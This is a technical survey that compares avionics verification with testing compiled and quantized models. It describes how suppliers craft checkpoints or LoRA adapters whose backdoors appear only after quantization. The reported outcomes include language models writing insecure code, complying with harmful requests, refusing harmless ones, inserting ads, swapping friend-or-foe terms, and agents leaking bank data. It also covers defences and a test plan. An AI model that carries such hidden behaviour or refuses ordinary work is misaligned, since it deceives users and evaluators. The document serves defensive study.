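ImpNet is the kind of problem that objective 9 of DO-178C addresses. An engineer who compared the compiled program with the model's graph would find three functions that match nothing in the graph, and would have to explain them. Branch coverage would be less useful, because the added functions check every input and the program selects its output by multiplication instead of a jump, so a coverage report could look complete. Finding the backdoor in the machine code alone is very hard, as Clifford and colleagues say, but a team that has the checkpoint can do better because it knows which operations the program should contain. It could also compile the checkpoint with an unrelated compiler and compare the two lists of operations.

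The crafted model would pass the same inspection, because an engineer can trace the multiplication and addition in 0.1 × x + 0.2 back to the original formula, and the compiler has added no branch. The rule also covers any "side effect" that a reader of the source would not see, and the changed rounding is arguably one. But nearly every compiled model contains many such changes, so listing them would not single out the harmful one.

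Proofs that treat the numbers as real numbers would pass it too, since the two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about an existing tool for verifying compilers, which looks for logical errors. Researchers who verify neural networks have known about this gap for years. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) argues that a verifier must model the arithmetic of the deployed implementation. That arithmetic depends on the hardware and batch size as well as the compiler. Szász and colleagues ran their deceptive networks in eight environments that varied in hardware and batch size, and three of the hidden behaviours appeared in at least one environment.

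A proved error budget would catch the crafted model. The team would have to prove that compilation changes no score by more than a small ε on any input, and the proof would fail because the model's trigger makes a rounding difference grow into a large change. Estimating ε from ordinary images would miss the backdoor, because those images don't activate it. Even with a small ε, compilation could flip near-ties, as in the GPU attack, so the team would also have to flag any answer whose score leads the runner-up by 2ε or less. With current methods, such proofs are realistic only for small networks.

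For larger models, a team could require the compiled model to match the tested one bit for bit, which removes the difference that the attack depends on but slows the model down. It could also run its backdoor detectors on the compiled model in the exact configuration users will get. Some detectors need gradients, which show how small changes inside a model affect its output, and compiled models often cannot supply them. Detectors that only change the input and observe the output would still run, though an attacker may have designed the trigger to evade them.

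Wang and colleagues recommend using the tested configuration as a reference for the optimized one. Running both on every request would cancel out the savings from compilation, but a team could check a random sample. If it reran 1% of requests, an attacker who used the trigger 100 times would have a 63% chance of being caught. The team should compare scores as well as answers, because a slight change in scores can flip the answer when there is a natural near-tie, while a backdoor like the one Chen and colleagues built changes the scores a lot. For a language model, both versions would have to process the same text at each step.

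## Backdoors that appear when a model is quantized

Compiling a model usually changes its scores by no more than about 0.000001, so an attacker who relies on a compiler's rounding has to magnify a tiny difference. Quantization changes the weights, and by much more. In the earlier example, the weight of 0.1234 lost about a quarter of its value at 4 bits. Since 2021, researchers have repeatedly built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once quantized with ordinary, correctly working software.

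### Why the checkpoint can look clean

With a step of 0.1, quantization rounds every weight from 0.25 to just under 0.35 to 0.3. Each weight in the checkpoint can therefore take any value in its interval without changing the quantized model. Many different checkpoints share the same quantized version, and they do not all behave alike.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that two checkpoints can have identical quantized versions but different scores and, when the top two answers are close, different answers. This is because moving one weight within the range that rounds to the same stored value gradually shifts the unquantized model's scores without changing the quantized version.

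This freedom matters because rounding errors don't always cancel out. In the earlier example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs, rounding typically changed the result by about 0.05, and by 2.5 in the worst case. A developer can expect a change near 0.05 from an ordinary checkpoint, but a supplier who chooses the checkpoint can aim for one much closer to 2.5.

The supplier then publishes the checkpoint on a model-sharing site, where reviewers test it and find that it behaves well. Users who quantize it to run on their own computers get the version that misbehaves. The supplier never needs access to the users' computers or software.

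### From image classifiers to language models

The early work used image classifiers. Quantization-aware training normally makes a model tolerate rounding, but Hong, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, used it to make rounding cause harmful behaviour. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, attacked models that users convert with TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, two standard tools for running models on phones. The detectors they tried could not find the backdoor in the full-precision models. After quantization, the backdoor worked on nearly 100% of triggered images, and accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as for a clean quantized model.

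*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) explains that these backdoor attacks are possible because a repository tests the uncompressed model, and the user who downloads and compresses it does not test it again. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) applies a similar idea to pruning, which shrinks a language model by removing weights.

A backdoored image classifier generally still needs a trigger in the image after quantization. In most of the attacks on language models, quantization is itself the trigger, and the model misbehaves on ordinary prompts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, were the first to show this. They attacked five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters so that three formats, one with 8 bits and two with 4, would all bring out the behaviour:

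| Model and behaviour | Full precision | Quantized, worst format |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b writes code with no detected vulnerability | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Phi-2 writes code with no detected vulnerability | 98.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemma-2b refuses a harmless request | 0.7% | 39.1% |
| Gemma-2b mentions McDonald's in its answer | 0.1% | 74.7% |

The original Phi-2 wrote secure code only 78.2% of the time, so the attacked checkpoint looked like an improvement. Safety training did not protect Phi-3-mini, whose quantized version still mentioned McDonald's in up to 72.3% of answers.

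The attacker could change the weights more in some models than in others. These formats set the step from the largest weight in each block, so a model with more large weights has wider intervals. Phi-2's intervals were almost twice as wide as StarCoder-1b's, and its full-precision and quantized behaviour also differed more. The researchers suggest that training methods that keep weights small could make a model harder to attack.

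### The GGUF formats

These first attacks targeted simple formats in which anyone can calculate exactly where each interval begins and ends. Many people instead run models in GGUF, a family of formats used by the programs llama.cpp and ollama. Its most popular versions choose the step by searching for the value that best preserves a whole group of weights. Changing one weight can therefore affect how the others round, which might have made these formats harder to attack.

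Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that it is not. An attacker does not need the exact intervals, because it is enough if most weights still round to the intended values. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B and two smaller Qwen2.5 models. For Llama, a single checkpoint aimed at nine GGUF formats, with between 2 and 6 bits per weight, gave these results:

| Behaviour | Original model | Attacked checkpoint | Its nine quantized versions |
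|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 100.0% | 11.3% to 44.4% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1% to 31.7% |
| Mentions McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9% to 85.9% |

Using more bits did not make the model safe. Even the 6-bit version wrote secure code only 30.8% of the time.

They also attacked four small chat models so that a 4-bit version would comply with harmful requests. The attacked models complied with 0% to 15% of the requests before quantization and 75% to 94% after. The original Llama 3.2 1B complied with 20%, while its attacked version complied with 4% before quantization and 92% after. A buyer comparing the original and attacked models before quantization would therefore have preferred the attacked one.

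With GGUF, the person who quantizes the model is often a volunteer who uploads the result for others. That person may distribute the harmful version without knowing it.

The attack worked only partly in formats outside the GGUF family. For a Qwen model, the share of secure code fell from 88.4% to 13.0% in the HQQ format and from 96.0% to 42.6% in GPTQ, which adjusts its rounding using sample data. But the McDonald's attack barely worked in either format, with at most 1.3% of answers mentioning McDonald's.

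### Attacks published in 2026

*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger version of the attack. In tests on four language models, the quantized versions refused harmless requests up to 86% of the time, complied with harmful ones up to 98% of the time and inserted an advertisement up to 92% of the time. The advertisement rate was up to 51 percentage points higher than with earlier methods.

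Dardini and colleagues attacked two models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian, a task where outputs feed directly into decisions. After quantization, "Hostile personnel at checkpoint" could come out meaning "Friendly personnel at checkpoint". Neither model made any of these swaps at full precision, but at 8 bits they swapped 56% and 83% of the terms, and in a 4-bit format called NF4, 82% and 85%. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to learn. The attack also lowered the full-precision models' scores on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 5 to 6 points, so a strict buyer who knew the original scores might have become suspicious.

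How well an attack carried over to another format depended on more than the number of bits. When Dardini and colleagues aimed the attack at 8-bit quantization only, one translation model swapped 84% of the terms at 8 bits, 46% in NF4 and 5% in two other 4-bit formats. The second model swapped 86% at 8 bits and 5% in NF4. A tester who used only a 4-bit format in which few terms were swapped could therefore have cleared a model that was dangerous at 8 bits.

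Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, studied agents, which act by calling other software. Their attack works only when the model is quantized and its input contains a trigger phrase. They tested it on six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using three kinds of action, such as sending data to an unwanted tool. None of the full-precision models took the attacker's action on triggered test inputs. In the worst of three quantized formats, the models took it on 76% to 100% of these inputs, and the rate was above 90% in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and action.

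In one demonstration, two servers ran the same 9-billion-parameter model file and differed only in a quantization setting. The full-precision server behaved normally, while the 4-bit server took the attacker's action on every triggered test. In another demonstration, a quantized agent in a simulated bank copied private account details into an outgoing payment. The trigger can also arrive in a tool's output, so the attacker does not have to control what the user types.

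An attacker does not even have to supply the model. Many developers download a trusted base model and add a LoRA adapter, a small file that adjusts the model for one task. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, left both the base model and the quantizer alone and tampered only with the adapter. Their adapters changed one kind of decision after the victim quantized the base model:

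| Task | Attacker's change | Full precision | Five 4-bit methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Unsafe to safe | 7% | 48% to 94% |
| Sentiment of financial text | Negative to neutral | 1% | 94% to 100% |
| Choosing a function | One function to another | 0% | 88% to 98% |

The 7% error rate does not reveal the backdoor, because a harmless moderation adapter made the same mistake equally often. The backdoored adapters also worked with quantization software that the researchers had not used to build them. In six such tests at 4 bits, they changed 40% to 78% of the targeted decisions, but at 8 bits they changed only 12% to 16%.

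### Noise and altered rounding

Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing pushes some of them into a neighbouring interval, so the result is no longer quite the model that the attacker prepared. In the 2024 study, Egashira and colleagues tried this on Phi-2 at 8 bits:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Secure code | Score on a coding test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 32.6% | 47.0% |
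| 0.001 | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

The middle setting works very well, but a defender has to find it. In the GGUF study, Egashira and colleagues got the best results with 0.001 for one model and 0.0001 for another. They could choose these values by watching the attack weaken, but a user can't do that without knowing what the attack is.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, compared noise with three more targeted defences. EFRAP changes the direction in which some weights round. LAC corrects each layer's outputs towards those of the full-precision model. QVec, their own method, moves every weight slightly in the direction opposite to its rounding error and then quantizes the model again. They tested two attacks on an image classifier with 200 classes, one based on the 2024 language-model method and the other on *Qu-ANTI-zation*. The table gives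 the share of triggered images that still received the attacker's label:

| Defence | 2024 method, 8-bit | *Qu-ANTI-zation*, 8-bit | 2024 method, 4-bit | *Qu-ANTI-zation*, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 99.0% |
| Noise | 28.0% | 4.9% | 56.7% | 99.2% |
| EFRAP | 0.3% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| LAC | 0.5% | 7.3% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| QVec | under 0.1% | 1.5% | 10.0% | 1.3% |

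Altered rounding was less reliable on other classifiers, where EFRAP left attack success rates of 47% in one test and 39% in another. The figures for QVec probably overstate how well it works, because its procedure chooses the strength of the correction by measuring attack success when examples of the attack are available, and a real defender would rarely have such examples.

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared defences more fairly on four language models by fixing most settings in advance. QVec, applied at a fixed strength, suppressed the attacks but lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 5 to 11 points. QuantGuard, which searches for safer rounding directions, cut attack success to below 4% in 35 of 36 combinations of model, attack and behaviour. The exception was Song and colleagues' attack on a Gemma model, where the quantized version still complied with 63% of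 harmful requests.

Seo and colleagues then tried a different kind of attack, which distorts the rounding grid itself. Most of the defences failed:

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| Noise of 0.001 | 58.7% |
| QVec | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, compact version | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, full version | 0.3% |

ReQOR runs 50 harmless prompts through the quantized model and measures how each layer's output differs from the full-precision layer's output. It then stores corrections for the largest differences alongside the quantized weights. The compact version adds about 3% to the model's memory. The full version raised average memory from 2.8 to 4.9 GiB, which cancels a good part of the savings from quantization.

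The result is encouraging, but the attackers in these tests did not know about ReQOR. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might design a model whose layers differ very little on harmless prompts. The method also treats the checkpoint as correct, so it would restore any backdoor already active in it.

### Honest error and a dishonest supplier

Object-code verification assumes that errors are unintentional. A compiler adds a branch because the language or the processor requires one, and its errors are unrelated to the tests a developer plans to run. But a dishonest supplier can study the usual tests and pick a checkpoint that does well on all of them before quantization.

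The avionics methods described earlier would mostly pass such a model:

- **Traceability.** Every stored integer comes from one weight in the checkpoint by a published rule. The quantized program contains no unexplained operation, so an engineer applying objective 9 would find no added code to verify.
- **Tool qualification.** A vendor could qualify the quantizer at the strictest level, TQL-1. The evidence would show that it rounds as specified, which is true.
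- **Sample programs.** CAST-12's approach would have engineers quantize some sample models and study the results. The samples would behave well, because the harm depends on the weights of this particular checkpoint.
- **Checking each output.** An independent program could recompute every stored integer from the checkpoint, and all of them would match.

A proved limit on the quantization error would help, but the bounds described earlier are probably too loose for a large language model.

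The methods work better when the quantizer itself is compromised. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that puts a backdoor into a model by controlling whether each weight rounds up or down. Recomputing the stored integers with a trusted quantizer would expose this. But the engineers would need to know the exact rounding method, because some legitimate quantizers also round certain weights away from the nearest value, either to improve accuracy or, in the case of EFRAP, as a defence.

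Conventional software has a partial counterpart to the crafted checkpoint. A dishonest C programmer could write code with undefined behaviour that looks harmless in review but behaves differently once a particular compiler has optimized it. Reviewers can ban such code, but there is no comparable rule for weights, because any set of numbers of the right shape is a valid checkpoint. Liu and Yan also found that the weight statistics of their attacked models matched those of clean ones to three or four significant figures.

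Avionics developers oversee the companies that write their software and can inspect how those companies work, but anyone can upload a model or an adapter to a public site. An evaluator who cannot vouch for the supplier should not treat a good result on the checkpoint as evidence about the quantized model, because an attacker would have made sure the checkpoint tested well.

### Testing the quantized model

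DO-178C's requirement to test the executable itself carries over to quantized models, because these attacks depend on nobody testing the quantized version. Egashira and colleagues wrote in 2024 that thorough testing of quantized versions would largely mitigate the attack. For example, if a quantized model mentions McDonald's in 75% of its answers, testing it with five unrelated prompts has a 99.9% chance of revealing the behavior. Tian and colleagues had already reported much the same for image classifiers, where their detectors reliably found the backdoor when they examined the compressed model.

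Testing the quantized model helps only if the tests measure the right behaviour. When quantized to NF4, one of the translation models swapped 85% of the friend-or-foe terms but still scored 31.3 on BLEU, only about two points below its full-precision score. A team that checked only translation quality would probably have approved it. Quantization can also weaken safety behaviour by accident, so a team has good reason to repeat its safety tests on the quantized model even if it trusts the supplier.

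Li and colleagues propose running the same labelled questions through the full-precision and quantized versions and counting the answers that change from right to wrong. They count separately for each type of correct answer so that averaging doesn't hide a failure on one type. With 60 questions of each type, this check rejected the malicious adapters in at least 99% of trials and harmless ones in at most 4%. A team can retrain a rejected adapter on the quantized base model. Retraining on up to 256 trusted examples cut the average attack success rate to between 0% and 6%.

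Those detection rates depend on how broad the attack was. In the financial and function-choosing tasks, the malicious adapters changed at least 88% of the targeted decisions, and the check rejected an adapter only if more than half of the answers of some type had become wrong. An attack that affected a third of those answers would have passed. A stricter limit would catch it but would also reject more harmless adapters, because ordinary quantization changes some answers too.

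An attack that needs a trigger as well as quantization is much harder to find. Without the trigger phrase, Liu and Yan's quantized agents never called the attacker's tool. When the attack was instead to insert a marker into an otherwise correct call, the agents inserted it on up to 13% of ordinary inputs, which a careful tester would notice. Liu and Yan recommend comparing the model's behaviour at every precision and also searching for triggers, but no search can try every possible phrase.

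A supplier can also plant an ordinary backdoor that works both before and after quantization. Comparing the two versions would not reveal it, because both respond to the trigger in the same way. Automatic scanners may also miss it. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) found that the defences it tested detected 20% of backdoors at full precision and none after 8-bit quantization, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. Tian and colleagues did succeed in scanning compressed models, so the outcome probably depends on the backdoor and the detector. A team that uses scanners should therefore run them on both the checkpoint and the quantized model.

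## A worked test plan for one quantized language model

This test plan is for an invented pharmacy chain that wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about medicines and check stock by calling another program. The chain downloaded an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters from a developer it trusts and tested it at 16 bits, where the weights take up about 16 gigabytes. It then used GPTQ to convert the model to 4 bits, which reduced the file to about 5 gigabytes so that it would fit on the small graphics card in each branch. The chain's test results are also invented, but the published measurements that guide its plan are real.

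### Recording what will ship

DO-178C calls for a software configuration index, a document that lists the exact executable, the files that went into it and the instructions for building it. A companion index lists the compilers and other tools. The chain could combine the two:

| Item | What the chain records |
|---|---|
| Reference checkpoint | A hash of each 16-bit weight file |
| Conversion tool | Name, version and full command line |
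| Calibration data | A hash of the sample texts GPTQ used to adjust its rounding |
| Deployed artifact | A hash of the 4-bit file |
| Text handling | Hashes of the tokenizer and the prompt template |
| Serving program | Exact build and every option |
| Target hardware | Graphics card model and driver version |

A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same fingerprint. Each branch can recompute the hash before it starts the model and confirm that it has the file the chain tested.

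The index should include the calibration data because two people who both used "4-bit GPTQ" may have made different models if their data differed. For quantization methods that also fine-tune the model, *Q-resafe* (2025) treats the choice of data as a safety risk in itself, and compares ordinary data with data that pair harmful instructions with harmful answers.

A hash of the weights does not cover the server's settings. A language model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which servers can store at lower precision to save memory. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, switched vLLM's cache to an 8-bit format without changing the weights. A Qwen model then complied with 30.3% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. A second 8-bit format, which keeps more significant digits, reduced this to 7.1%. The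 chain could therefore deploy exactly the weights it tested and still lose refusals if someone changed the cache format.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

The chain can argue that some of its earlier evidence still applies because the conversion did not change what that evidence covers. It need not repeat its review of the model's licence or training-data documentation, and its tokenizer tests remain valid if the tokenizer's hash is the same.

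A low score on a test of ability can often carry over to the quantized model too. If the 16-bit model failed nearly every question on a hard chemistry test, rounding its weights is unlikely to have made it good at chemistry. But this argument doesn't hold if the model scored badly because it refused to answer, since quantization can weaken refusals.

It would be tempting to check that the 4-bit model still writes well and assume that its refusals survived as well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, a standard measure of text quality improved or fell by less than two points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with GPTQ or AWQ, another 4-bit method. Some examples:

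| Model | Method | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The largest losses were in models much smaller than the one in the chain. The format also mattered a lot. No GGUF version with four or more bits changed its refusal rate by more than three points, according to the study's main judge, a language model.

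Other studies found smaller effects. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers to 83.3% of harmful English prompts at full precision and 78.7% after GPTQ quantization. The standard deviation was about three points, so the drop may be partly noise. Gemma 7B became very slightly safer. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) covered 24 settings on four benchmarks and also concluded that the effect depends on the model.

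*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) is the closest match to the pharmacy's use. In that paper, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 37.3% of harmful medical requests at 16 bits and 30.7% at 4 bits. It therefore lost at least one in six of its refusals, and more if it began refusing some requests it used to answer. Med42-8B, a medical model, lost about one in twenty.

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) ran a wider range of tests on Qwen3-4B, with 300 prompts each. Simple 4-bit rounding raised the model's compliance with requests to deceive from 42.7% to 53.7%. Compliance with unsafe requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0% with simple rounding but fell to 11.0% with AWQ. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about three points, so of these changes only the rise in deception is clear. The 4-bit model followed precise instructions almost as well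 as before (82.3% against 83.3%), but its success rate on real users' messages, which are often vague, fell from 66.0% to 57.7%.

The chain can use these results to decide where to look, though none of them can stand in for its own tests. It might settle on 8,000 prompts:

| Test | Prompts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical requests | 3,000 | Refusals can fall while quality holds up |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 500 | A damaged model may refuse these |
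| Requests to mislead someone | 500 | Clearest safety loss in Qwen3-4B |
| Medicine questions with known answers | 2,000 | Individual answers can change although accuracy does not |
| Stock checks | 1,000 | Tool calls can go missing or break, as Moonshot's test of Kimi K2 deployments revealed |
| Real customer messages | 1,000 | Tidy benchmark prompts may hide a decline |

The second test matters because a damaged model can wrongly refuse requests as well as wrongly comply with them. When Xu and colleagues quantized Yi-9B's cache to 2 bits, the model complied with more unsafe requests and also refused 85.2% of safe ones, up from 2.0%.

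The chain should also count incoherent answers separately, because a judge could mistake some of them for compliance. In a smaller Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, Agnihotri and colleagues found that compliance with unsafe requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6% at 4 bits, but 42% of the answers were so repetitive that they counted as incoherent.

### Divergence and flips

The chain now runs both versions on the same prompts and compares either the probabilities they give to each possible next token or their final answers.

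The usual measure for probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If P is a token's probability in the 16-bit model and Q its probability in the 4-bit model,

divergence = sum over all tokens of P × ln(P / Q)

It is 0 when the two models agree exactly. Suppose that a reply to a dangerous request can begin with only three words:

| | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "That" | Divergence |
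|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1, 16-bit | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Request 1, 4-bit | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| Request 2, 16-bit | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 | |
| Request 2, 4-bit | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.0009 |

The divergence for the second request is about 26 times smaller, yet the most probable word changes from "Sorry" to "Sure" only for that request. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proves that grouping tokens into broader answers, such as "refuse" and "comply", cannot increase a related measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence. A small value for tokens therefore guarantees a small shift in probability between refusing and complying, but a small shift is enough to change which is more probable when the two are almost equally probable.

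Comparing the quantized model's answers with the original's directly detects changes that accuracy can hide. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. Across six quantization methods and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

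Dutta and colleagues explain why gains nearly cancel losses by looking at the model's lead, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B had an average lead of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

At those rates, a model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right before quantization would lose 30 right answers. It would also change 53 wrong answers, and if between a third and a half of those became right, it would gain 18 to 26. Accuracy would fall by about one point at most, while roughly 50 answers would switch between right and wrong. The gains would not help a customer who asks one of the 30 questions the model used to get right.

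Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, count gains and losses separately:

new score = old score + (gains − losses) / number of questions

Researchers at ByteShape, a company that publishes its own quantized models, compared 28 GGUF versions of one Qwen model and 41 of a coding model. Over the whole range, versions with higher divergence from the original scored worse. Among the versions closest to the original, however, divergence had no detectable relation to the overall score. It mainly tracked how many answers flipped, and was little help in determining whether they flipped for better or worse. The finding suits ByteShape's interests, but it held for 14 variants of the measure. The chain can use divergence to reject a badly damaged version, but should not use it to choose between two good ones.

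For refusals, Xu and colleagues use a one-sided measure, the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. Suppose the chain gets these results on its first 1,000 dangerous requests:

| | 4-bit refuses | 4-bit complies |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit refuses | 850 | 50 |
| 16-bit complies | 30 | 70 |

The refusal rate falls only from 90% to 88%, but the model no longer refuses 50 of the 900 requests it refused before quantization, or 5.6%. Pairing the answers also gives a more sensitive test. If the answers are treated as two separate samples, the two-point drop is 1.4 standard errors. With paired answers, only the 80 requests that changed matter. The 50 lost refusals and 30 new ones give a net loss of 20, with a standard error of about √80 ≈ 9, so the drop is 2.2 standard errors. The chain should read the answers to all 50 requests that the model no longer refuses, because one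 answer that explains a lethal dose matters more than several mildly careless ones.

A team can also search deliberately for prompts on which two precisions disagree, as *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Some of those 80 changes may not be caused by quantization, because answers can vary from run to run even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

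A customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is, because the batch size varies and the routines split long sums differently for different sizes. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the differences arise because a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. The operations that a language model uses to generate text give identical results when repeated on identical batches.

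Batch-invariant computation fixes the order of additions regardless of the batch. For example, a routine that adds up results for 1,000 earlier tokens might normally divide them into two blocks or four, depending on how many cores are free. The batch-invariant version always uses blocks of 256, 256, 256 and 232. With such routines, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Deterministic inference is slower. Thinking Machines Lab's test took 42 seconds instead of 26, which is 62% more time or 38% less output per second. (*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) mistakenly reports the 61.5% increase in time as a loss of throughput.) LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average of 34% more time and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. On a shared server, the slowdown affects every request. In *LLM-42* (2026),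 Gond, Kamath and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the server's total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

Newer methods make output repeatable with less overhead. Gond and colleagues generate text the fast way, recheck it in fixed-size groups, and regenerate it from the first token that differs, so most of the overhead falls on requests that need repeatability. *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch to a fixed size and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant computation.

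Like batch size, the reuse of stored work can change a model's output. Servers reuse this work when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared runs with and without this reuse, sending requests one at a time so that batch size could not vary. For Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp, the outputs differed in 37.4% of multi-step tasks at 16 bits and 82.5% in a 4-bit GGUF format. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token and every probability. A separate mathematics test showed no detectable change in average accuracy, although some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

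The chain uses a different server and format, so it should measure its own noise by running each version against itself. If 1% of answers change between two runs of the 16-bit model, it should not attribute the first 1% of changed answers between versions to quantization. It could then compare the two versions in a deterministic mode, and repeat the safety tests with the production settings customers will get, under realistic load. It should run borderline requests several times each, because *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that run-to-run variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8.

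### What 3,000 passed tests show

Suppose the chain fixes the lost refusals, perhaps by switching to another 4-bit format, and the new version then passes all 3,000 dangerous requests in a fresh set. If it fails on a fraction p of such requests, the chance that it passes n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

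For n = 3,000, the bound is 0.1% with no failures and about 0.16% with one. After one failure, the chain would have to process about 4,750 prompts in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to 0.1%.

The prompts must be independent draws from the requests the model will receive. If staff wrote 100 requests and reworded each one 30 times, the effective sample size may be much closer to 100 than to 3,000, and the bound for 100 is 3%. Running one prompt 30 times has the same problem. Even with 3,000 independent prompts, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.11% if the judge detects only 90% of failures.

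If the branches together receive 10,000 dangerous requests a year, even a failure rate just under the 0.1% bound would mean about ten harmful answers a year.

The 0.1% bound also doesn't cover a trigger that is missing from the test prompts. If a hidden phrase appeared in one ordinary message in a trillion, 3,000 prompts would have a 3-in-a-billion chance of including it. The failure rate on ordinary messages would still be far below 0.1%, but an attacker who knew the phrase could cause a failure every time. Drawing more prompts from the same source would hardly help, and researchers have built quantization backdoors, so the chain's trust in its supplier matters.

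Aviation researchers recognized the limits of testing long ago. Butler and Finelli start from the same formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a flight system must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, its mean time to failure must be at least about 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

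They also reject the popular solution of having separate teams write several versions and combining the outputs by vote. The versions' small failure probabilities can be multiplied together only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A vote between the chain's 16-bit and 4-bit models would be even worse, because both come from the same training.

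Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that relying only on a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest", and a bound of 0.1% fits that description.

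Language models have an advantage here because a team can run one on thousands of machines at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a slow system if engineers can test it much faster than it runs in service. A bound of one in a billion would require 3 billion prompts. At one second each, the prompts would take 95 years on one machine but about three and a half days on 10,000. The harder part would be finding 3 billion independent, realistic requests and judging the answers reliably.

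### Deciding when to test again

Avionics developers analyse each change to decide which verification they must repeat. The chain could agree on rules in advance:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New checkpoint, quantization method or calibration data | All 8,000 prompts |
| New prompt template, tokenizer or cache precision | All 8,000 prompts |
| New build of the serving program | Identity check, then everything if it fails |
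| New graphics card or driver | Identity check, then everything if it fails |
| Same file copied to another branch | Compare hashes and settings |

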